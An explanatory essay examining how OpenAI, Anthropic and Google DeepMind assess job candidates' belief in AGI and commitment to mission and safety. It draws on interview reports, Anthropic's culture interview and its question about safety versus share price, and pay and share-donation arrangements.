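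In a June 2025 conversation with the investor Garry Tan, Altman said that when OpenAI announced it would go for AGI, 99% of the world thought it was crazy, but the idea resonated with the other 1%. Many of these people were smart and had nowhere else to go, he said, so OpenAI could gather them in one place. The percentages are a figure of speech, and "nowhere else" is an exaggeration, since people who believed in AGI could also apply to DeepMind. Altman recalled in the same conversation that DeepMind had seemed "impossibly far ahead" in 2015, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware*.

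Altman added that it is very hard to get people to believe in a mission when a company is doing the same thing as everyone else. OpenAI stood out in 2015, which helped, but winning believers should have become harder once several rich competitors were also pursuing AGI. By 2025, Candela described a "massive amount of applications" for every new job. Joining OpenAI no longer put a career at risk, and for many applicants it would have been the best line on their résumé. If the company still wanted mostly believers, its interviewers would have had to screen out some of the people its odd reputation used to put off.

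An interviewer can ask whether a candidate believes in AGI, take that belief for granted while asking about something else, or make it a condition of getting the job. The candidates' accounts from these years include one clear case of taking it for granted. In *Member of Recruiting Staff Interview* (2022), an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a recruiter whom OpenAI hired recalls being asked in October 2021 about the biggest challenges to making AGI safe and beneficial for all of humanity. A sceptic could still have answered well by saying that the hardest part is writing safety rules for a machine nobody can describe yet, without mentioning that they expected this to remain true.

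Two candidates whom OpenAI rejected for recruiting jobs reported milder questions. One recalled being asked "What do you want to see from AI in the future?" in a 2022 review reproduced in Glassdoor's *Recruiter Interview* (2024). The question doesn't mention AGI, and better medical scans would have been a good answer. The other was asked to "sell" OpenAI, according to Glassdoor's *Tech Recruiting Interview* (2023). Since part of a recruiter's job is persuading people to join, this request may have tested persuasion more than conviction.

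OpenAI executives told Levy they doubted that sceptics would fit in, which is the nearest thing to a hiring condition from this period. But they were describing who would be comfortable at the company, and Levy's article doesn't show that interviewers had instructions to check for this.

### What candidates have reported since 2024

OpenAI has continued to ask candidates about their motives in various forms. A recruiter who accepted an offer in early 2024 reported being asked "Why OpenAI and this role?", according to the same Glassdoor page. Another candidate, who had an hour-long phone interview in November 2025, recalled on Glassdoor a question about how OpenAI started and what sets it apart from other companies. That question mostly tests whether the candidate has read about the company. One person on the same page wrote that interviewers assessed "cultural alignment", but the only question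 they listed was about keeping up with changes in technology.

The fullest account comes from a new graduate who applied for a software engineering job and apparently interviewed in January 2026. In Exponent's *Software Engineer (New Grad) Interview Experience*, the candidate says the final stage consisted of a coding interview and a behavioural interview on consecutive days. The behavioural interviewer worked on AI safety and seemed to have a checklist of questions. He asked why the candidate wanted to work at OpenAI and then, "What are your opinions on AI safety?"

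The candidate said that safety was a big part of their interest in the company. The two of them went on to discuss OpenAI's mission, what AI safety should mean and how regulation fits in, and the candidate thought it felt more like a lunch conversation than an interview. OpenAI made an offer. The interviewer asked about safety, and AGI may well have been in the background, but the candidate doesn't report any question about whether it was possible. They also thought that OpenAI was testing general engineering ability first. The account can't show what would have happened to someone who called the whole subject overblown. This interviewer might have enjoyed the argument. (Exponent's *Why do you want to work at OpenAI?* lists the question as one that candidates have reported, but one of the reports behind it is this same graduate's, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

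Other candidates remember interviews that were almost entirely about work. In Glassdoor's *Senior Technical Recruiter Interview* (2025), a candidate OpenAI rejected that June lists two questions, one about their most difficult hire and one about their trickiest hiring manager. They felt they hadn't given "the exact signal" the interviewer wanted. When they asked what separates a good recruiter from a great one, the answer seemed to them mostly personal opinion, not a shared standard. If OpenAI's recruiters had no shared standard for judging recruiters, they may also have lacked one for judging commitment to the mission.

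A candidate for a marketing job describes a more demanding process in Exponent's *Growth Lead (B2B / ChatGPT Team) Interview Experience*. OpenAI sent the behavioural questions in advance, and almost all the real evaluation happened in the follow-ups. Interviewers wanted to know exactly how the candidate thought, how they had won colleagues' agreement and whether they had been responsible for important business results. The candidate, whom OpenAI rejected, doesn't mention AGI and came away thinking that the company wanted someone closer to a senior leader.

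OpenAI's advice sheet describes interviews as "a two-way street", but a candidate for a sales-related job in Sydney wrote on Glassdoor in March 2026 that the process felt one-way, with many questions directed at them. In Exponent's *OpenAI Senior Product Manager Interview*, another candidate warns that "the mission can be misleading". This candidate recommends asking friends about the company's norms because interviewers were very picky about answers. It isn't clear whether the candidate found the mission misleading about the interviews or about the work. Either way, a candidate with friends at OpenAI would find it easier to sound aligned than an equally committed candidate without them.

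### No known rejection for disbelief

None of these candidates says that OpenAI rejected them for doubting AGI. The closest case is a front-end engineer in Glassdoor's *OpenAI Interview Questions* who applied mainly to practise for other interviews and was rejected after two technical tests. The engineer adds that the rejection was for the best because "our values don't align", but reports no question about values. If anything, the case shows that someone with little interest in joining could get past the recruiter's call.

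The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't screen for belief. Companies rarely explain rejections in detail. The candidate from the 2022 review got a standard message after a full set of on-site interviews, and the front-end engineer got an email the next day. A candidate rejected for scepticism might reasonably blame the coding test. There also seems to be no public account of OpenAI knowingly hiring someone who thought AGI was impossible, though the annual vote Hao described suggests many employees once thought it was a long way off.

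Even a candidate who heard an explicit reason might be hearing one interviewer's opinion. In April 2024, according to another review on the Glassdoor recruiter page, an OpenAI recruiter told an applicant that people from big companies such as Google and Meta tended not to succeed there, and that "we're not looking to hire people from those companies". The applicant pointed out that nearly the whole recruiting team came from such companies. Candela, who had spent ten years at Facebook, joined OpenAI around then and was running the recruiting team a little over a year later.

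OpenAI's interviewers probably assume that candidates have some belief in AGI and seldom ask about it directly. But six of the 13 anonymous accounts here come from people who applied for recruiting jobs, and none is recognisably from a researcher. Belief in AGI is most likely to matter in research interviews, because there it is partly a technical judgment. A researcher who thinks that today's methods will never lead to AGI would propose different experiments from one who thinks they need only more computing power. A hiring manager could reject the first researcher because of those experiments without asking about the mission.

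## Anthropic's culture interview

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic asks about values in a separate session called the culture interview. Mills reported in August 2026 that every candidate has one, with a nominated employee who works from suggested questions instead of a full script.

Guides for applicants differ on how long the culture interview lasts. Pelaez gives 45 minutes, while *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions* (2026), a guide from the coaching firm interviewing.io, gives an hour. According to interviewing.io, it is one of five sessions in the final round for software engineers, along with two coding interviews, a system design interview and a call with the hiring manager.

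The interviewer probably isn't the candidate's future manager. This is an advantage, because a manager who badly needs another engineer may overlook a poor answer about ethics. But the culture interviewer doesn't seem to have a veto. Interviewing.io reports that Anthropic's interviewers try to reach a consensus, and that the hiring manager decides if they can't.

### Since day one

In the short video *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (Bain Capital Ventures, 2024), Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". Amodei, who had led recruiting at OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, advised founders to write down their values early, with examples concrete enough to change what employees do, and then to assess candidates for those values as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warned, hiring can be "a lot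 of vibes", and interviewers choose people who resemble themselves.

Suggested questions only partly solve this problem. If one candidate describes a moral conflict and another describes harsh feedback, the interviewer will have trouble comparing them and may prefer whichever candidate was nicer to talk to. Rapid growth also makes consistency harder. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in January 2026 and more than 5,000 by late November. Even if it had rejected nobody, it would have needed more than 50 culture interviews a week.

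In *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei*, a podcast from the investment firm Sixth Street that January, Amodei said that Anthropic had "perfected" the interview over five years. She listed mission alignment, integrity and collaboration among the qualities it looks for, then stopped to avoid giving away all the topics. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published any evidence that people who do well in the interview behave better once they join.

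Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. He said that with 2,500 staff he could no longer be involved in every model and product, but could still help people work together. Employees at some other AI companies had started fighting each other, he said, and he wanted everyone at Anthropic to trust that their colleagues were there for the right reasons.

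He didn't say how much of this time he spends on hiring. Most of what he described happens after people join. He speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, takes questions, and writes frankly on its internal messaging system. He said he can be "entirely unfiltered" only with people he trusts, so it matters whom the company hires.

These talks also make it harder to judge the interview by its results. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reported that his essays, memos and talks had established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. An employee who shares those beliefs after a year may have already held them at the interview or adopted them after hearing roughly 25 of the talks.

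### Seven values and the questions that fit them

Anthropic doesn't publish which interview questions go with which of its seven values, so the pairings below are guesses. The questions in quotation marks come from candidates' reports, and the others are examples of what an interviewer could ask.

| Value | A question that would fit | Status of the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act for the global good | When did you choose what was better in the long run over what was easier that year? | Inferred |
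| Hold light and shade | "What do you think could happen if AI weren't monitored or safe?" | Documented (Pelaez) |
| Be good to our users | When did your work hurt someone who wasn't a customer, and what did you do? | Inferred |
| Ignite a race to the top on safety | "How do you balance delivery with security concerns?" | Documented (Exponent) |
| Do the simple thing that works | When did you give up a clever solution for a dull one? | Inferred |
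| Be helpful, honest, and harmless | "Tell me about a time you received negative feedback and how you handled it." | Documented (Exponent) |
| Put the mission first | "Have you had concerns or critiques about Anthropic's approach or direction?" | Documented (Exponent) |

Even the documented questions may not all come from the culture interview. Pelaez sorted questions that candidates for various Anthropic jobs had posted on Glassdoor into types. One is a request to present the hypotheses, methods and limitations of past research, which sounds much more like part of a research interview. Exponent's questions are somewhat better evidence because the firm cites individual candidates' accounts for each, but there are only six accounts.

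Several of the values have little to do with AI. In Burleigh's *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (2026), Boris Cherny, who runs the coding tool Claude Code, said Anthropic looks for generalists, people with low ego, and "empiricists", who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer tells them it's wrong. Low ego closely matches "Be helpful, honest, and harmless", under which Anthropic describes itself as a low-ego organisation, and empiricism closely matches "Do the simple thing that works". Daniela Amodei told ABC News that the company wants people who are "kind and compassionate and curious", according to Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*.

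"Ignite a race to the top on safety" is more specific to Anthropic. The theory is that if Anthropic improves its safety practices, competition will force rivals to do the same. Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that researchers who came to Anthropic for its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, were telling rival labs they might have been more interested if those labs had one. The rivals then started their own, she said. Fore reports that Dario Amodei now asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. A candidate who thought the race to the top was mostly marketing might be uncomfortable doing this.

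#### Hold light and shade

Daniela Amodei explained this value by saying that many security companies concentrate on preventing bad outcomes, while other companies concentrate on the wonderful things their technology might do, such as curing cancer. She said Anthropic has to do both. The company describes both the potential risks and the potential benefits of AI as "unprecedented".

The documented question about unmonitored AI covers only AI's risks, the "shade" in "light and shade". An interviewer could test whether a candidate also sees the benefits by asking what they most hope AI will do, though this is an inference. Exponent warns that enthusiasm for AI without any acknowledgment of its risks is a red flag, so a researcher who thinks most talk of danger is exaggerated would probably struggle. A candidate who saw no benefits at all would also have trouble with this value.

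The hospital engineer could answer honestly about both benefits and risks from her own work, since her software got urgent patients seen sooner but ranked older patients too low. But an interviewer who wanted to hear about unprecedented ones might find the example too small.

None of the values mentions AGI. According to Lightspeed's *How Anthropic is building better, safer AI models* (2025), when an interviewer asked Daniela Amodei how far along the path to AGI we are, she replied that in many ways tools are already better than people. She said Anthropic prefers to ask about the practical implications. She is therefore less likely to want a culture interview to test whether candidates think AGI is coming.

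#### Put the mission first

Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and writes that a shared purpose lets staff act quickly instead of pursuing competing goals. An interviewer could ask about a time when the candidate gave up something of their own for a common aim, though this question is inferred. A scientist might describe abandoning a nearly finished paper to help colleagues fix a fault. The documented question about safety and the share price instead asks candidates to imagine a financial sacrifice.

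Dario Amodei's account of the company suggests how the question about critiques of Anthropic fits with the value it seems to contradict. He told Patel that everyone agrees about the mission and is "debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". His sister similarly described leaders telling one another that a decision was wrong. So Anthropic officially welcomes disagreement about methods but leaves less room for disagreement about the goal.

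People can disagree about what is part of the mission and what is only a method of pursuing it. The economist who thinks no company should be building AGI could say she fully accepts Anthropic's aim of making sure "powerful AI goes well for everyone" and objects only to building it as a method. Anthropic would probably answer that building AI is part of the mission. Her interviewer would have to decide whether she was a thoughtful critic or someone who had rejected the job's basic premise, and two interviewers could reasonably decide differently.

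### A moral quandary

Exponent lists "Tell me about a time you had a moral conflict with the work" as a behavioural question, citing three candidates' accounts. The question is similar to the moral quandary question that Mills reported.

Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that Anthropic assesses integrity by looking for difficult decisions people have made to stand up for their values, "whatever those are". Taken literally, this means a candidate can do well with values that are unrelated to AI or that the interviewer doesn't share.

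The payroll manager with no opinions about AI could therefore have an excellent answer. Suppose her employer had classified 40 night cleaners as self-employed to avoid paying them overtime. She noticed the pattern in their timesheets, checked the law, and refused to approve that month's pay until the finance director reclassified them. She lost her bonus. The dispute also delayed the cleaners' wages by nine days, and one of them never forgave her.

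The interviewer would learn that she can spot a moral problem in routine paperwork, that she checked the facts before acting, and that she made a personal sacrifice. If she brings up the delayed wages herself, that would also show she thinks about the harm she causes while doing the right thing. The interviewer could test all of this by asking whom she consulted and what she would have done if the finance director had found someone else to approve the payments.

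But she chose the story, so the interviewer won't hear about any earlier job where she noticed something similar and kept quiet. Other candidates may have behaved well for years without facing a dramatic conflict, or may have signed an agreement that stops them from describing one. These candidates could more easily answer the hypothetical version that Exponent also lists, which is whether they would do work that conflicted with their morals.

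Interviewing.io reports that interviewers ask follow-up questions about how candidates felt at the time and how they feel now, and that several candidates compared the interview to therapy. Feelings are harder to check than events. A former colleague could confirm that the wages were late, but not that the payroll manager lay awake worrying about it. An interviewer who weighs emotion heavily may favour people who talk about it easily, and they aren't necessarily the people who would refuse to approve the payments.

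According to the same guide, Anthropic asks referees how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work. If so, it could use their answers to check the most important parts of the candidate's interview stories.

### "Why Anthropic?"

Anthropic also asks candidates about their motives in writing, before anyone has spoken to them. Willison found the question on an application form in February 2025, and by that May it was on every job posting, according to Fortune. An answer of 200 to 400 words is short, but having to write one may discourage people applying to 50 companies at once.

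Anthropic said it wanted applicants to write without AI so that it could understand their personal interest in the company and evaluate their communication skills. An applicant can have one without the other, since someone deeply worried about AI might write clumsily and a professional copywriter could write a moving page about a company she had only just heard of.

The job adverts vary in how much commitment they call for. In one standard passage, Anthropic gives the "enormous social and ethical implications" of AI systems like its own as a reason for wanting diverse perspectives, and doesn't require applicants to hold any particular view. An advert for a recruiter, copied in Simplify's *Recruiter AI Research*, is more demanding. Its desired qualifications include a deep interest in AI safety research, passion for AI's potential and a "realistic assessment of its risks and limitations".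 That is very close to "Hold light and shade", but a recruiter needs to understand what researchers care about anyway.

Candidates then have to answer "Why Anthropic?" again, aloud. Interviewing.io writes that technically strong people fail the recruiter's call because they can explain why they want to work on AI but not why they want to do it at Anthropic. Exponent claims that every interviewer asks the question.

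Candidates can prepare for some of the culture interview. In Taro's *Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2024), a rejected engineer describes spending more than 20 hours listening to Anthropic's podcasts because the recruiter had asked them to. The only interview question they list was to design Claude's chat service, and they thought the time would have been better spent studying system design. After 20 hours of podcasts, almost anyone could explain what makes Anthropic different, so an interviewer would learn little from a fluent answer about why the person had applied.

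Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. Older work is more convincing evidence of interest, because a candidate who wrote a blog post about AI's risks two years before applying can't have written it to please the recruiter.

### Do most strong candidates fail here?

Several coaching guides claim that most candidates fail the culture interview, including engineers who do well in the technical rounds. The Interview Guys attribute the claim to recruiters quoted in other guides. Design Gurus' *Top Anthropic Behavioral Interview Questions (and How to Answer Them)* calls it "widely reported" without naming a source.

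The claim that Anthropic's culture interview "is where most candidates fail" seems to originate with a guide by interviewing.io, which attributes it to "Anthropic recruiters". The guide gives no figure and doesn't say who the recruiters were or how many it is citing. At the top, the firm says its information comes from conversations with Anthropic engineers, so it may have heard the recruiters' opinion second-hand. Further down, the guide says "many candidates" instead of "most candidates". The firm also uses the guide to sell coaching by an Anthropic engineer.

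The claim that the culture interview is where most people fail is ambiguous. Suppose 100 engineers reach the final round and 40 of them fail, 15 because of the culture interview, 13 because of coding and 12 because of system design. A recruiter might well make the claim because more candidates failed the culture interview than any other, even though 85 of the 100 passed it. The recruiter could also make it if 60 had failed the culture interview.

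The closest available figure is for a technical test, Anthropic's take-home for performance engineers, who make code run faster. Over 1,000 people have taken it, and dozens of them now work at the company, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Keeps Passing Its Own Company's Job Interview*. Even if "dozens" means 99, more than nine in ten did not end up there. Some must have passed the test and then failed a later stage or turned down an offer, but many presumably never reached a culture interview.

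Anthropic has explained the design of that test in some detail. Candidates had four hours at first and later two, since engineers rarely have deadlines of less than an hour, and they worked unobserved in their own software. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a similar explanation of why a conversation of 45 minutes or an hour should reveal someone's values.

Candidates' reports don't give a usable pass rate. Taro, a careers site for software engineers, calculates a pass rate of 0% from 32 reports by people who interviewed for software engineering jobs at Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic does hire software engineers, so the people who post these reports can't be typical of the people it interviews.

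Exponent makes a more modest, more believable claim. Citing one candidate's account, it reports that recruiters warn applicants they can pass the technical rounds and still be rejected on culture fit. This is consistent with Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic has turned away talented people, but neither source shows that most strong candidates are rejected for this reason.

### What candidates describe

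Few candidates have published accounts of the culture interview, partly because many never get that far. The blog post *I failed my Anthropic interview* lists an hour-long culture interview among the planned stages, but the candidate was rejected before reaching it.

Another engineer probably passed the culture interview but still didn't get a job. In Taro's *Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2025), the candidate writes that the technical interviews went fine. Reference checks and the search for a suitable team then took more than three weeks, and Anthropic rejected the candidate because no team was a match. Interviewing.io places that search after the final round, which includes the culture interview, though the order may have been different in 2025.

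Accounts from people Anthropic hired are even scarcer. Cherny has described what the company looks for, but not how his own interview went. Interviewing.io quotes a recent candidate who found the process "so easy and thoughtful" compared with other companies', without saying whether that person got an offer. Moneycontrol reports Dario Amodei's claim that two employees who left came back within two weeks and apologised. The story reflects well on the company's culture, but two people out of several thousand are too few to show that the interview is a good way to choose employees.

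The guides agree that candidates should be willing to criticise Anthropic. Interviewing.io advises that "thoughtful disagreement lands better than agreement", and Pelaez recommends healthy scepticism. There seems to be no public account from anyone who disagreed openly with the company in an interview and was then hired. The closest case is the Blind user who gave an unwelcome answer about the share price, but Mills doesn't say whether that person got the job.

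The advice could still be right, since candidates report that Anthropic asks for critiques. But interviewing.io also warns that people who can't explain why Anthropic's emphasis on safety matters tend not to get through. Disagreement is probably safest when it concerns how the company pursues safety. A candidate could argue that Anthropic releases models too quickly and still sound committed to its purpose. Arguing that the dangers of AI are imaginary would be riskier.

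### Concern about safety or knowledge of it?

About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, according to its careers page. The company has hired this way from the start. Daniela Amodei told Lightspeed that two-thirds of the first 15 or so employees had physics doctorates, and that Anthropic trained physicists to do machine learning research through what it called the "Physicist Pipeline".

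This shows that Anthropic will teach machine learning to people who are good at something else, but those people may already know about AI safety when they arrive. A physicist who has never trained a model may have read about AI risk for ten years.

The reported questions suggest that how much candidates need to know about AI safety depends on the job. Pelaez lists one for research engineers about the most pressing unsolved problem in AI alignment, which they couldn't answer well without knowing the field. An accountant could give a sensible answer to a question about what might happen if nobody monitored AI. Pelaez thinks candidates don't need to be safety experts but do need to care about what they are building. Similarly, for non-technical jobs, Anthropic's careers page mentions "a genuine interest in the mission" but not knowledge of safety research.

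Candidates may also need to know Anthropic's own arguments. Interviewing.io recommends reading two long essays by Dario Amodei and the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, then watching at least one long interview with Amodei. A management consultant could finish this list in a weekend, while a nurse who had seen a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose might be very worried about AI without having read any of it. An interviewer who listened mainly for familiar ideas would probably favor the consultant, even though the nurse would have more to say about a moral quandary.

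## Anthropic's question about safety and the share price

In its culture interview, Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. This is the interview's most widely reported question, and candidates need no knowledge of AI safety to answer it. The applicant who described it to Mills, the Axios reporter, spoke anonymously for fear of hurting their chances of other jobs.

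### What candidates remember

The milder version that other applicants remember, about safety and revenue, is easier to discuss because Anthropic has faced such trade-offs. It lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Mills adds that it isn't clear whether these choices cost the company money overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached number one in the US app charts. An interviewer could ask whether a candidate would have made the same decisions, and why. The harsher version has no similar history to discuss, because Anthropic has never stopped developing AI.

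If Anthropic stopped selling AI, its share price could plausibly fall to zero. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing for investors, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic still had to pay even a third of those commitments after it stopped selling AI, shareholders might well get nothing. Most of the staff would presumably lose their jobs too, although the reported question is only about the stock.

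The most detailed answer comes from the Blind user who told an interviewer that they would not be happy, and that they would want to combine doing good and staying ethical with "building a sustaining business". They describe their answer as "no", which suggests that this interviewer asked whether they would be happy about the crash. Hardly anyone would be, even if they thought the decision was right. The rest of the answer avoids the choice, because the business doesn't survive in the imagined case. If the interviewer really was displeased, it may have been because the candidate avoided the choice rather than because they were honest about money.

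The two former employees told Mills that the question was not previously part of the process, but the Blind posts place it in 2025. The employees could have left before then, or worked with interviewers who never picked it. The date matters because *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) presented the question in August 2026 as something Anthropic was "now" asking, amid concern about the coming windfall. If candidates were already hearing it in 2025, Anthropic was using it at least seven months before anyone reported that concern.

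### Dario Amodei's doubts about newer staff

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), published on 3 August, first reported the concern. It cited an unnamed source who said that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later Mills reported, also from an unnamed source, that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The two sources could be the same person, and neither report quotes Amodei.

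He had sounded happier in public in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding the company together. He may have changed his mind as the company grew and the flotation approached, or he may be more candid in private.

The August report attracted a lot of mockery. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* collected some of it, including the reply "Breaking: people work for money". The engineer Gergely Orosz made the better point that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, so its chief executive has little right to complain. But high pay also makes the worry more reasonable, because it attracts people who would work just as hard for any company that paid as much.

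A year earlier, Amodei had better evidence of his employees' commitment than an interview can provide. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, reported that many of them were turning down offers from Meta and that he would not match rival salaries to keep them. But employees who stayed also kept their Anthropic shares. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the flotation price, so someone who cared only about money might have stayed as well.

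### What the answer costs

Suppose Anthropic is considering the researcher who expects AGI within three years and finds most talk of danger overwrought. The job comes with about 12,000 shares, worth $1,000,000 at the November 2026 offer price of $83. If Anthropic gave up on AI and the stock went to zero, he would lose all of that money whatever he had said in the interview. He therefore loses no money that day by saying "I would accept it."

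It could also earn him a lot. If he thinks the right answer would raise his chance of an offer from 20% to 30%, the increase is worth $100,000 to him on average, before counting his salary. The payroll manager, who would take the job without any shares, gains much less from the same answer. So the applicant who most wants the grant has the strongest reason to say he could do without it.

A candidate who would not accept the loss can say that he would, and the main thing that might stop him is a dislike of lying. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates would truly accept the loss and 40 would not. Of those 40, 30 claim that they would and ten admit that they wouldn't. If Anthropic rejects those ten, all of whom told the truth, the share of remaining candidates who would truly accept the loss rises only from 60% to 67%.

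The question also fails to separate people who support Anthropic's plan from people who oppose it. The economist who thinks no company should be building AGI could give the most enthusiastic answer, because she would be delighted if Anthropic stopped. The hospital engineer might feel sick about the money and still think the company had done the right thing. Anthropic presumably cares less about her feelings than about whether she would help shut the models down or campaign to reverse the decision, so an interviewer could learn more by asking what she would do.

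### The case for asking anyway

The question can still be useful even if the interviewer detects no lies, because candidates learn from it that Anthropic might deliberately destroy the value of their shares. Someone with a large mortgage and an offer from a less cautious company can take that into account. If he withdraws, he avoids a job he would have regretted, and Anthropic avoids hiring someone who would have resented such a decision.

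Candidates who join have told a future colleague that they accept that safety decisions could lower the share price. If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons two years later and the stock falls by a third, a manager facing an angry team can remind them that the company raised this possibility before hiring them. An interview answer is not legally binding, but people are often reluctant to contradict what they have said.

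The views of ordinary employees also matter because of how votes in the company are divided. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors ever wanted to stop and the founders didn't, employees could therefore have a formal say, and those who cared mainly about the share price might help the founders block the directors.

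The question may also expose candidates who have never considered the trade-off. Someone who says "safety comes first" might have nothing to add when the interviewer asks what evidence would justify stopping, or whether the answer would change if a rival carried on. The question probably worked better for this before August 2026, because now anyone can read it in the news, and candidates who pay for coaching can practise the follow-ups too.

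### Fixed offers and donated shares

Anthropic has two arrangements that involve actual money. First, it doesn't negotiate pay, a source told Axios. Accepting a fixed offer is evidence of a candidate's motives only if another company is offering more. If a rival offers a researcher shares worth $1.4 million and he chooses Anthropic's $1 million, he has given up $400,000, at least on paper. Even then, he might take the smaller grant because he expects Anthropic's shares to rise faster. Many candidates probably had no better offer to refuse, since in August 2026 the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, Fore reports. A company could also refuse to negotiate simply to stop good hagglers from earning more than equally skilled colleagues.

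The second arrangement is more revealing. According to its careers page, Anthropic matches the shares that employees donate, one for one, on up to 25% of their grant. An employee with the invented grant could donate about 3,000 shares worth $250,000, which Anthropic would match, and keep roughly 9,000 worth $750,000. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), and longer-serving employees get a three-to-one match on the shares they pledge. The match also costs Anthropic's other shareholders money, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

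Giving up $250,000 is far better evidence of unselfishness than a good interview answer. But employees pledge shares only after they are hired, so Anthropic can't use pledges to choose between applicants. A pledge also shows general generosity rather than agreement with Anthropic about AI. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes hopes that employees will support causes from global health to animal welfare.

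Generosity can give people a good reason to dislike the imagined crash. Canelakes cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion when the stock traded near $95. At $83 they would be worth about $136 billion. An employee who had promised her shares to a malaria charity might be more upset by a crash than a colleague who had planned to buy a boat. If she told an interviewer so, he could easily mistake her for the kind of person Amodei is worried about.

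### After the flotation

The loss has been easier to picture since the flotation on 19 November, because employees can now look up what their shares are worth. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Over those three sessions, the hypothetical grant would have lost about $287,000 without Anthropic making any decision about safety. By 30 November, when the stock closed around $105, the grant would have been worth about $1.27 million.

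In the long run, though, the flotation may make the question less demanding. Most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, but employees can sell their shares after that. Suppose a new employee receives 12,000 shares in four equal yearly parts and sells each part immediately at $83. If Anthropic gave up on AI after two years, she would have $500,000 and would lose only the other half. A long-serving colleague who had kept $40 million in shares would have much more to lose, but probably had the culture interview years ago.

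The IPO also brought in outside shareholders, who would share the loss. Applicants read that the mission comes first, but Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Blind user's wish to do good while sustaining a business sounds rather like that legal duty. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but Mowshowitz thinks it understates Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic warns applicants about that willingness more bluntly than it warned investors.

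How seriously to take the warning depends on how likely Anthropic is to stop. In June, the company's own institute recommended that the world preserve the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay in a personal newsletter, contrasts this with a company filing from the same week that put a price on continued development. The essay argues that this isn't hypocrisy, because Anthropic had already made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions that spring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published after the flotation, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely. He believes that it can be built safely.

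In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. A candidate who agreed could answer the share-price question sincerely and then ask why Anthropic hadn't already paused.

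It isn't clear whether interviewers have changed the question since Anthropic went public. Fore mentioned it again on 1 December, but attributed it to an Axios report from earlier in the year and included no new account from a candidate.

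## How Google DeepMind asks about mission and safety

Google DeepMind tells applicants less than OpenAI or Anthropic does about how it judges their commitment. Its interview guide mentions neither a culture interview nor AGI, but candidates have reported both. One account includes what seems to be the most direct question about belief in AGI reported at any of the three labs.

### What DeepMind tells applicants

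The guide dates from late 2025 at the earliest, since it recommends trying Nano Banana, an image model Google released in August 2025. Google DeepMind describes a four-stage process, much like the other labs', that usually takes four to ten weeks and is conducted mostly by video.

DeepMind describes many of the interviews as competency-based, meaning that interviewers look for evidence of abilities the job requires. Scoring criteria are fairly easy to write for an ability like teamwork. An interviewer could give one point to a candidate who claims to consult colleagues, and three to a candidate who explains how a colleague's objection changed the plan. Criteria for how strongly a mission "resonates with you personally" are much harder to write, and DeepMind doesn't say whether it has tried. The phrase comes from a list of ways to prepare, where it appears between reading the company's blog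 and trying its models, so interviewers may not score personal resonance at all.

DeepMind also asks candidates to explore its "core values", but doesn't list them in the guide. It advises candidates to say when they aren't sure of an answer, because the company values "curiosity and intellectual honesty". This advice is mainly about solving problems, but a candidate could reasonably follow it if asked when AGI will arrive.

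DeepMind's most explicit requirement is that employees vouch for the mission alignment of anyone they refer. They can't refer a stranger who contacts them on LinkedIn. Someone who worked with a hospital engineer for three years, for example, would know whether she really refused to sign off on an untested model, which an interviewer can't observe. But the colleague may never have discussed AGI with her, and probably wants her to get the job. DeepMind doesn't explain what vouching involves or whether anyone checks. People who apply through the company's website don't need anyone to vouch for them.

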